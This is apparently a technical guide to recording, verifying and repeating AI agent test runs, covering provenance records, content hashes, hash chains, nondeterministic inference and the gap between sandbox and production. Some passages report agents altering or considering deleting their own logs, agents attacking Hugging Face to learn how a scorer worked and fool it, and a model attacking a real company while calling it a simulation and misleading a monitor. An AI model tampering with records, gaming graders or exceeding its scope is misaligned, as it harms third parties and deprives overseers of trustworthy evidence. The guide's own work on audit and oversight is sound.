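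agent(run:support-agent, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(run:retailer, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
actedOnBehalfOf(run:support-agent, run:retailer)

activity(run:order-lookup)
used(run:order-lookup, run:order-row)
wasGeneratedBy(run:order-reply, run:order-lookup)

activity(run:model-call-3)
used(run:model-call-3, run:message)
used(run:model-call-3, run:prompt-v12)
used(run:model-call-3, run:order-reply)
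used(run:model-call-3, run:tracking-reply)
wasGeneratedBy(run:refund-request, run:model-call-3)
wasAssociatedWith(run:model-call-3, run:support-agent, run:prompt-v12)

activity(run:refund-tool)
used(run:refund-tool, run:refund-request)
wasGeneratedBy(run:refund-row, run:refund-tool)
```

To find out where the £40 refund came from, an engineer starts at the last line and works backwards. The refund tool created the row from a request, and the third model call produced that request. That call used the customer's message, version 12 of the prompt, the courier's reply and the result of the order lookup, which came from one row of the orders database.

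These records show what information the model had when it requested the refund, but not which parts it relied on. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, the new version of the support agent might query the courier and ignore the answer. The records above contain no "wasDerivedFrom" line because there is no evidence to support one.

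*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, places the same limit on its records. They link a model call to the tool calls and decisions that followed and list any missing evidence, but they aren't meant to explain why the model acted.

Testers can find out whether the courier's reply mattered by changing it. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that records one run, then reruns the agent with all but one of the tool replies unchanged. If the agent still refunds the lamp when the courier reports it as out for delivery, the reply probably had little influence.

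### Extensions for AI agents

PROV is a general model and has no special types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It classes AI agents as PROV agents, model calls and tool runs as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. It also links each model call to the model's name, provider and settings.

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an AI agent chooses how to print the next one, partly based on its earlier choices, so one bad decision can affect every layer above it. With linked records, an engineer can trace a bad decision back to the sensor data and forward to the layers it affected. Souza and colleagues tested this on an imitation of the printing process, which was still in development, and didn't measure the overhead of recording. The only details their software stored about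 the agent were its ID and name. The retailer would have to add the versions of its agent's prompt and tools, since it is testing those.

Some useful relations are harder to record, such as whether one piece of text supports or contradicts another. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV covers use and generation but has no direct way to express support or contradiction. For example, a tracking reply of "lost" supports the refund, while "out for delivery" contradicts it. Software can automatically log that the model received the reply, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the refund.

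OpenTelemetry's conventions, which are designed for monitoring, specify much of the same information. Their basic unit is a span, a record of one timed operation. A span for a model call can hold the model requested, the model that responded, the settings and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process). A span for a tool call can hold the tool's name and, if the user opts in, its arguments and result. Spans are good for finding slow or failed calls, while PROV is better for tracing a refund to a database row. A recorder can produce both, as *NovaFabric* does.

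Neither approach has become a complete standard for agents. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that keeps its own lab notebook, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what to record from an agent run. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. The field names may still change, so the retailer should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

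### What to capture at each level

A full record of a test run has four levels.

| Level | What to record | What it could reveal in the lamp test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, retrieved documents and every tool reply | The courier listed the parcel as delayed, not lost. |
| Configuration | Fingerprints of the model, prompt, tools, harness, machine image and network policy | Half the runs used last week's prompt. |
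| Intermediate state | The context at each step, visible reasoning, tool calls, memory, and differences in files and databases | The refund policy had dropped out of the context before the model decided. |
| Outputs | The final answer and every attempted side effect, including refused ones | The agent requested two refunds, and the second one failed. |

The retailer can't take a fingerprint of a model that it rents, because it doesn't have the model's files. The best substitute is the exact version name that the provider returns with each response, recorded along with the settings. The name in the request isn't enough, since a provider may use one general name for a series of versions.

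Visible reasoning is the text that some models write before they act. It often helps engineers find the step where a run went wrong, but it is the model's own account and may leave out the real cause. Some providers return only a summary of this text.

Attempted side effects need to be recorded both as tool calls and as network requests, because one tool call can send several requests. Suppose the model asks for one refund, the reply is slow, and the refund tool sends the request again. The payment system receives two requests, but the tool is at fault, not the model. The two levels also need to be counted separately. Older *NovaFabric* records could show twice the real number of model calls, because the recorder counted network requests along with the calls that caused them.

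A record can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. AISI's Inspect limits a command's output to 10 MB by default. Its built-in sandboxes cut the beginning of longer output and still count the command as successful. AISI advises writing long output to a file and then reading the file, because reading a file that is too large produces an error.

Even a tool designed to capture whole runs may miss a lot. In ten test scenarios, *NovaFabric* recorded every model call and every call made through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models. But it captured only about 65% of what the scenarios' descriptions called for, because it didn't yet cover some types of event. It can also record more than its user expects. As of October 2026, its "minimal" setting still stored full prompts and responses. So the retailer should run one test, open the record and compare it with the table above.

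### What the agent reported and what the machine did

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent's software reports and what can be observed on the machine. A tool call in the agent's log doesn't prove that the command ran, and a new process on the machine doesn't show which agent started it.

The support agent can't run commands, so the retailer needs only two independent checks. Comparing the sandbox database before and after the run shows which refunds went through, and the gateway's log shows which tracking queries left the sandbox. A coding agent can start programs that start other programs, and its own log may list only the ones it started directly.

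Testers have to watch the operating system to see the rest. *AgentSight* (2025) describes doing this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The tool reads the agent's system calls and its exchanges with the model from outside the agent, so developers don't have to add recording code to the agent.

A simpler method is to list the running processes at short intervals. This works on most operating systems but misses any process that starts and ends between checks. Wong and Chen's tool uses this method and links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. In their tests, it correctly made no link when several processes fitted. But when the right process was missing from the record and only one other process fitted, the tool linked the command to that process, which could lead a tester investigating a deleted file to blame the wrong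 agent.

### Content hashes

Much of a test record is repetition. A thousand runs may use the same prompt, tool descriptions and machine image, and each model call repeats most of the previous call's context.

Recorders use content hashes to avoid storing the copies. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The same data always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Two different files could in principle share a number, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

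The recorder names each file by its hash. Before saving a prompt or machine image, it calculates the hash and checks whether it already has a file with that name. If it does, it stores only the reference. A 2 GB machine image used in a thousand runs then takes up 2 GB instead of 2 TB. The hash also serves as the fingerprint in the configuration record, so an engineer can check whether two runs used the same prompt by comparing hashes instead of reading the prompts.

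The saving is largest for the context. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each adds 50 kB of text to the context. Storing the whole context at every step takes 50 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 41 MB per run. Storing each new piece once takes 2 MB, and the lists of references needed to rebuild every context add about 26 kB.

Hashes don't help with files that are nearly the same. If a program changes one byte of a 200 MB database file, the hash changes and the recorder saves another 200 MB. Copy-on-write storage avoids this by saving only the changed blocks. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, uses it for the sandbox's files.

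A hash is also a poor way to hide personal data. Anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match, so the retailer has to mask the data before it calculates the hash.

### How much space a record takes

Text takes up little space. A thousand runs of 40 steps each, at 50 kB a step, come to 2 GB. The lamp test has about five steps, so a thousand runs of it would need 250 MB.

Disk changes take up far more space than text, especially for coding agents, which install packages and compile programs. If each run changes 200 MB of files, a thousand runs add 200 GB, a hundred times as much as the text. But many of those files are the same in every run. If 180 MB of the 200 MB are identical packages, using content hashes to store them only once reduces the total to about 20 GB.

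The bare list of events is smaller still. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions, reports that a compressed record of eight events takes about 1.1 KB. At 10,000 runs a day, a month of these records comes to about 330 MB. Including the text that the model reads can multiply this by ten to a hundred. Recording only events saves a large share of the space, but the full record may be small enough to keep anyway.

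Testers rarely keep a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. A model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer for each token generates 1.3 MB per token, or about 26 GB for a run of 20,000 tokens, compared with 2 MB for the text of a long run. A company that rents its model usually can't obtain these numbers, and few engineers could interpret them. With an open-weight model, researchers can recalculate them later from the recorded text, apart from small rounding differences, so only the text is worth keeping.

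### How much recording slows a run

How much recording slows a run depends mainly on what testers record. The prototype in *Proof of Execution*, which logs events as they pass through a gateway, added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This was 65.9% of the time for a trivial task and 4.4% for a batch of simultaneous tasks. A lamp test takes at least 2.5 seconds of model time, so the same delay would add about 0.1%.

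Watching the operating system slows a run more. In Wong and Chen's tests on three workloads, their portable recorder increased the typical running time by between 62.3% and 408.8%, so the workload it slowed most took about five times as long. An agent that mostly waits for a model would probably slow down less. *Agent-Warden* (2026) explains that recording inside the kernel also uses processor time, both to run a small program at every relevant system call and to build the record afterwards.

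Full snapshots of a running machine are slow too. *DeltaBox* (2026) timed two existing sandboxes that save a virtual machine's memory and files, at 840 and 1,072 milliseconds per snapshot. Taking one after each of 40 steps would add 34 to 43 seconds to a run. Saving files took at most 11% of the snapshot time, and most of the rest was spent saving the machine's memory and resuming it. Testers can therefore save file differences at every step and take memory snapshots only at the few points from which they might want to restart.

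Whatever level the retailer chooses, it should record the old and new versions in the same way. Otherwise, the slower recording might cause time-outs in only one version.

### Finding the step where two versions part

Suppose both versions refund the lamp, and the final databases are identical. The traces show that the new version never asked the courier.

| Step | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
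| 1 | Looks up the order | Looks up the order |
| 2 | Queries the courier | Requests a £40 refund |
| 3 | Requests a £40 refund | Writes the email |
| 4 | Writes the email | Replies to the customer |
| 5 | Replies to the customer | |

Comparing the traces row by row shows a difference at every step after the first, although only one action is missing. Aligning the traces first works better. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a tool that converts each action to a standard type, aligns the two runs, and marks the blocks of actions that are unmatched or in a different order. In this example, it would mark the tracking query.

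The size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. *AgentDiff* (2026) counts how many consecutive steps after the first difference match nothing later in the original run, which separates short detours from changes that alter the rest of the run. But the missing tracking query would score close to zero, because every later action of the new version also appears in the old one. The query is still the most important difference in the test, because without it the new version would also refund a parcel that was about to arrive.

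Testers therefore have to decide which differences count. *SWE-Trail* (2026) gives a language model one successful and one failed attempt at the same coding task and asks for the earliest lasting difference that bears on the outcome. The model has to ignore differences in wording, harmless reordering and equivalent ways of reading the same file. It can also answer that it found no meaningful difference. A model that is told which run failed may treat any unusual step as a mistake, so a second stage hides the outcome and shows only the information each agent had at the point of difference and what it did next.

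Comparing two traces seems to work better than reading one. *AgentFixer* (2026) tested this on 26 pairs of successful and failed runs. Comparison produced better explanations for 12 pairs and about equally good ones for the other 14. *NovaFabric*'s comparison tool found all 140 changes that its developer planted in recorded runs. Planted changes are easier to find than real ones, though, because two real runs usually differ in many places and most differences don't matter.

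Once the retailer has found the step where the versions diverged, the record also helps narrow down the cause. At step 2, the hashes of the customer's message and the order record match, so both versions had the same facts. Only the model and the prompt differed, so the cause was the model, the prompt, a combination of the two, or chance. If the hashes of a tool reply had differed before the versions diverged, the new version might have been responding to different information.

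To tell the remaining causes apart, engineers can take the recorded context from step 2 and run that step alone 100 times with each of the four combinations of old or new model and old or new prompt. If the new model skips the courier 60 times with either prompt and the old model does so only twice, the model is responsible. If skipping is common only when the new model is used with the new prompt, changing either one might fix it. This test takes 400 short model calls instead of 400 complete conversations, and engineers can run it only because the recorder kept the whole context.

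### What each view gets right

The argument for recording everything is strongest for text in a sandbox. The text takes little space and hardly slows the run, and engineers need it to reconstruct the step where two versions diverged. Masking removes much of the privacy problem. Even OpenTelemetry, which leaves the content out by default, considers full recording suitable before production if the volume is manageable and the storage meets any applicable privacy rules.

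Search time also matters less in testing, because a tester can wait for an answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* was concerned with systems that need one before they allow the next action. Searches can also be fast in a large record. In a record with 10 million links, *NovaFabric* traced the effects of a faulty item through five links in at most 45.5 milliseconds for 99% of searches. A record of that size would hold 25,000 runs of 40 steps each if every step added ten links.

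Recording selectively makes more sense for memory snapshots, operating-system events and live traffic. A shadow test or canary release handles real customers' messages, and masking will miss some of the personal details in them. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping message content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only references in the trace.

Selective recording requires somebody to choose what to record before knowing what went wrong. The retailer can partly avoid this by recording everything during a run and deciding afterwards what to keep. It could keep the full record of every failure, every run in which the two versions differed and a random sample of the rest, and reduce the others to summaries. But if a fault comes to light months later in a run that had looked normal, the full record of that run may be gone.

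### A receipt for every run

An October 2026 opinion column in SC Media addresses this last problem. It uses the hypothetical case of an outside company that tests a model and discovers three months later that it had set up its harness wrongly. Often the company couldn't tell a customer which of its tests had used the faulty set-up, because the logs had expired or nobody had recorded which tests had picked up a change to the configuration.

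The column's answer is that every evaluation should leave a receipt. This would be a dated record of the harness version, the network policy in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether the run shared services with other customers, and where to find the remaining evidence. For one of the retailer's runs it might look like this:

```yaml
run: lamp-0417
date: 2026-12-04
model_requested: support-model-2
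model_served: support-model-2-1120
safeguards: standard
prompt: sha256:9f2c...
tools: sha256:41be...
harness: sha256:c07a...
machine_image: sha256:e5d1...
network_policy: sha256:7a30...
network_check: courier status page only
shared_services: [gateway-3]
trace: sha256:b816...
```

The network check has its own line in the receipt because a policy file shows only what engineers intended. The tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic were supposed to have no internet access. A receipt that recorded only the intended policy would have been wrong for every run that could reach the internet, so the harness has to test the connections and record the result.

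At 1 kB each, receipts for all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs would total about 141 MB. If they had included the result of an accurate network check, they would also have shown how many of those runs had a working connection, which is still unclear. Receipts can't show what an agent did with the connection, so a tester would still need the full traces for the runs that had one.

SC Media's column recommends that customers' contracts require a testing company to tell them about any serious fault in a system their tests used, even if it found the fault during somebody else's test. The contracts would also let customers ask which of their past runs the fault had affected. The retailer can likewise check which runs a fault affected in its own sandbox. If it discovers in March that its gateway has been letting other requests through since December, it can search the receipts for that gateway, read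 the traces it still has, and repeat the tests whose traces it has deleted.

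## Can the record be trusted, and can the run be repeated?

A test record is useful months later only if it was accurate when the harness wrote it and nobody has changed it since. Engineers may also want to repeat the test to see whether the same thing happens, which is harder with a language model than with most software.

### Where the recorder sits

The system under test should not be able to write to its own record. A coding agent that runs out of disk space may delete the log folder without any bad intent, and an agent that expects a program to grade its record has a reason to make that record look better. A log stored on a single-use machine is also lost when the machine is deleted.

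METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of OpenAI's agents realised that they could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers, but concluded that the authoritative record was somewhere else, and METR thinks they were right. METR and Redwood still found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been altered in places.

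The recorder should run outside the sandbox, under an identity that can add entries but not change or delete them. The harness should send it each event as it happens, so a crash loses very little. For a refund, for example, the recorder should make one entry before the tool runs and another when the result comes back. Engineers can then start by looking at any request that has no recorded result.

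A recorder outside the sandbox can still store false information, because it can record only what it receives. The retailer should compare the trace with logs from sources that get their information by another route, such as the gateway and the host machine. If the gateway's log were a copy of what the harness reported, a match between that log and the trace would not show that the trace was accurate. Each log also needs its own login, so that one stolen password isn't enough to alter them all.

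METR used a comparison of this kind to check how complete its transcripts were. It took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. The agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because most had small gaps.

The retailer can do the same by picking 100 requests at random from the gateway's log and looking for each in the traces. If it finds all 100, the traces are probably missing less than 3% of requests. It should also look for traced requests in the gateway's log, because a tracking query missing from that log may never have left the sandbox.

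### A hash chain, with one entry changed

Whoever administers the log store can usually still change it. A hash chain lets other people detect this. Each entry gets a fingerprint that covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, for example the run's number. Suppose the courier reported the lamp as out for delivery and the new version refunded it anyway. Later, someone who wants the new version to pass changes the courier's recorded reply to "lost" so the refund looks right. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

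| i | Entry r(i) | Original h(i) | Recalculated h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent queries the courier. | 4b1e | 4b1e |
| 2 | The courier replies "out for delivery", later changed to "lost". | 93c7 | 21f8 |
| 3 | The agent requests a £40 refund. | d05a | 7e60 |

If the culprit changes only the text, the check fails at entry 2, because the log has 93c7 but the new text gives 21f8. Replacing 93c7 with 21f8 moves the failure to entry 3, whose fingerprint depends on entry 2's. If the culprit replaces that fingerprint too, every entry matches and the log passes the check.

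The only remaining sign is that the chain now ends in 7e60 instead of d05a. The retailer can notice this only if it has stored d05a somewhere the culprit can't reach, such as another team's account. The stored fingerprint also exposes a log that someone has cut short, which would otherwise pass as intact because the first two entries still form a valid chain. It doesn't show which entry changed, so in a long run the recorder should send its latest fingerprint to the separate store every few steps to narrow down where the change occurred.

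The chain protects entries only after the recorder has written them. If a faulty tool returns "lost" when the courier's status was "out for delivery", the chain preserves the false reply. If an event never reaches the recorder, the chain shows no gap. The harness can number its events before sending them, so that a missing number exposes any that fail to arrive, but only an independent log can reveal an event the harness never detected.

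### Three things people mean by repeating a run

| Kind of repetition | What happens | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Software returns the stored outputs, and the model doesn't run. | Whether the scorer or a repaired tool handles this exact run correctly |
| Re-execution | The model runs again with the same inputs, settings and starting data. | Whether the model still produces the recorded output under those conditions |
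| Repeated trials | The whole test runs many times, with its normal variation. | How often each version fails |

Playback gives the same result every time, so repeating it doesn't show what the model would do next time. Re-execution does test the model, and if the new output matches the recorded output, that is also some evidence that nobody has altered the record of it. But the retailer wants to know which version makes fewer mistakes, and that takes repeated trials.

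Telling two versions apart usually takes more runs than people expect. Suppose the old version fails 3 of 100 runs and the new one fails 6. The gap is 3 percentage points, but its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.03 × 0.97/100 + 0.06 × 0.94/100), or about 2.9 points, so the two versions could easily be equally good. With 1,000 runs each and the same failure rates, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap.

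One of the Anthropic incidents shows how misleading a single run can be. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped attacking a company once it realised the company was real. Researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, and in most reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic now says the original stop may have been luck.

### Why outputs differ even at zero temperature

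A language model gives every possible next token a score. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

In practice, a model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". For an agent, the first difference might be a choice between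 querying the courier and paying the refund, which would change the rest of the run.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server changes the order of addition depending on how many requests it processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. When the server has few requests, the graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum between two of its units, which calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With more requests, the units are already busy, so one unit adds all four numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, that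 difference can change which one the model selects. The retailer's test may therefore give a different result depending on how many requests the model provider's other customers send at the same time.

Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model generates text, the unpredictable order in which a GPU's units finish causes almost none of the variation between repeated runs, although many engineers blame it. When the researchers repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

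Hardware can also affect a test's score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all at temperature zero. Accuracy varied between them, though much less when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A team that repeats somebody else's test on different GPUs may therefore get a different score even if it makes no mistakes.

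### What it costs to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the researchers improved one component.

Later estimates of how much server capacity is lost by fixing the order of addition range from almost none to a large share. Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. In one measurement, the time to generate the next token for a batch of requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. With their own method, it was 32.6 milliseconds. The method processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, so that the GPU adds in the same order each time.

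At the other extreme, *EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time rose by only about 1.8%. The developers measured this on their own system, with software written for one family of GPUs, so other teams may not get the same result.

Making output repeatable for one user can also slow down responses for others. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests in progress, only one of which needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%. A company that runs its own model should therefore keep repeatable tests off the server that answers customers.

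A setting called "deterministic" may not remove all variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They varied the batch size, how the software divided up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations, then compared the models' scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A different score doesn't always lead to a different token, so some mismatches may be harmless, but the retailer would have to test the setting with its own model before relying on it. Qin and colleagues also built a system that passed all 5,488 comparisons, though it is slower than either program's normal mode.

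Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the model, settings, hardware and software versions stay the same. A retailer that wants to repeat a run next year has to record all of these and keep a matching machine.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic output is the wrong goal and testers should look at the spread of results over many runs. It cites work in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages when the same tests were repeated at temperature zero. The argument is right for choosing between two versions of the support agent. A deterministic agent that gets the same lamp message 100 times gives the same result each time, but a slightly different message might have produced another. Identical output is still very useful for tracing a bug, because engineers can change one thing and know that any difference came from it.

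A retailer that rents its model usually can't make a run repeat exactly, because it can't control how the provider batches requests. It can store every output for playback and run enough trials to compare how often each outcome occurs.

### What investigators learned from old transcripts

Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the following day. But it had relied on AI agents to find runs that might have had internet access, and they missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar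 severity.

Transcripts were also poor evidence of what a model believed. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Researchers later showed each tool reply from that run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions came with a clear statement that the system was real.

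The model's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was at risk. A log of network addresses doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

Reruns from points in the transcript also showed how quickly an instruction could lose its effect. When researchers added a reminder of which systems were in scope just before Mythos 5's next step, it stopped immediately in 90% of the reruns. When they put the reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic warns that such reruns don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, partly because another model simulates the tools' replies. The model being tested may also continue harmful behaviour because the earlier part of the transcript contains it.

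Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also revised the likely motive. The agents seemed to be trying less to steal answers than to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

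Their report is frank about its limits:

- Most transcripts lacked small parts of the run, and some ended early.
- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to reconstruct these, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading. They made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.
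- They couldn't exclude subtler alterations that they had failed to detect.
- They couldn't query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The missing times would have been easy to record. Losing access to the model is harder to avoid, and a retailer that rents its model faces the same problem whenever the provider retires a version. If the retailer expects to need to re-execute a run, it should do so before the version is retired.

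### How long to keep the records

If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, those from January would have been gone by August, when it found the fourth incident.

The reason to delete records is to protect the people in them. A trace may contain a customer's address, complaint and purchases, and a thief who breaks into the log store gets years of this information at once. EU data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it. The case for deletion is strong for shadow tests and canary releases but much weaker for sandbox runs on masked data, where the retailer can reasonably keep full traces for a year or two. Receipts contain almost no personal data, so it can keep them even longer.

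Removing a customer's message from the hash chain would break the chain, so the retailer can store the message elsewhere and include only a hash of it. Before hashing, the recorder adds a long random number to the message so that nobody can work out a short message by trying likely ones. If the customer asks for deletion, the retailer deletes the message and the random number, and the chain still passes its check.

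The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must keep any logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

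Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another delay.

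A support agent that answers questions and refunds lamps probably isn't high-risk under these rules. It probably would be if the retailer also let it decide which customers may buy on credit. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model might well count as such a change, so the retailer should get legal advice first.

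## How far does a result in the sandbox carry over to production?

Even a complete and trustworthy record covers only what happened in the sandbox. The retailer wants to know how the new version will behave with real customers, and at least eight differences between the sandbox and production can affect that.

| What differs | How it can change the support agent's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Data | The copy lacks the duplicate and half-finished orders that confuse an agent. |
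| Services | The real courier limits queries, changes its formats and sometimes stops replying. |
| Load and hardware | Before Christmas the tools reply late, and the agent repeats a request or gives up. |
| Elapsed time | A test takes a minute, but a customer may reply two days later, when the order has changed. |
| Users who react | A customer who gets a curt reply writes again, or learns which wording produces a refund. |
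| Other agents | A customer's own AI assistant writes the messages, or another agent has left notes on the order. |
| Safeguards | A filter or approval step that exists only in production stops a bad refund, or blocks a good one. |
| The model's beliefs | A model that suspects a test follows the policy more strictly, or takes less care because no money is at stake. |

### The gap between the two failure rates

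Let *s* be a version's failure rate in the sandbox and *p* its failure rate in production. The gap *g* is the difference between them:

p = s + g

Subtracting the old version's equation from the new version's gives the true effect of the change:

p(new) − p(old) = [s(new) − s(old)] + [g(new) − g(old)]

A sandbox test measures only the first bracket. If the second is large enough, the test can recommend the worse version:

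| | Sandbox | Production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| New version | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Change | 1 point better | 1 point worse | 2 points wider |

At 100,000 requests a day, the retailer would expect 1,000 fewer failures and get 1,000 more.

Even a fairly realistic sandbox can produce these numbers. Suppose the sandbox is accurate for 95% of live requests, but the other 5% involve something it never produces, such as a courier that has stopped replying. If the old version fails 24% of those requests, its live rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24%, or 5%. If the new version fails 63% of them, its live rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 63%, or 6%. In general, if *u* is the share of live requests that the sandbox doesn't cover and *m* is the failure rate on them, g = u(m − s).

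The gaps between sandbox and production failure rates cancel out when a problem missing from the sandbox affects both versions equally. An outage that ruins 1% of conversations, whichever version is running, adds 0.96 percentage points to the old version's failure rate and 0.97 to the new one's. A test without the outage understates both rates but gets the difference almost exactly right. The measured difference can be wrong when a version's own behaviour determines how often the problem occurs. For example, the courier's query limit can stop a version that checks each parcel five times without affecting one that checks once.

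There is some evidence that gaps often cancel when agents are compared. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left the agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between a strong agent and a weak one. But the retailer's two versions are probably close in performance, and agents with similar scores can swap places without lowering the correlation much.

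### Data and customers

Even a sample taken from production leaves things out. For most of their forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments, temporary chats and all business traffic, so their live failure rates describe only the rest of ChatGPT's use. If the retailer's masking software can't handle photographs and drops every message that has one, the test will contain few complaints about damaged goods, and a new model that is bad at reading photographs will look fine.

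Tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how well an agent would do with real ones. The simulated customers that Seshadri and colleagues tested made the agent look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. If two versions of an agent have different strengths, sandbox results could therefore be too low for one and too high for the other.

The measure of success can also differ between the sandbox and production. Zhou and colleagues found that automatic scores based on fixed rules were unrelated to how people judged the quality of the agent's service. A harness that checks for exactly one £40 refund doesn't measure whether the customer had to explain the problem three times.

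### Hardware and load

Hardware is one of the few differences between sandbox and production that researchers have varied while holding everything else constant. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. These ranged from no cap to a strict setting that gave each container exactly the memory and processing power the benchmark recommends and stopped any container that exceeded those amounts.

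The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest setting. Raising the cap to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because agents could now solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory.

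The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another set of coding problems. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, having five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Resource limits can also favour one version over another. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which works under tight or loose limits. The memory limit therefore partly determines how the two kinds of model compare.

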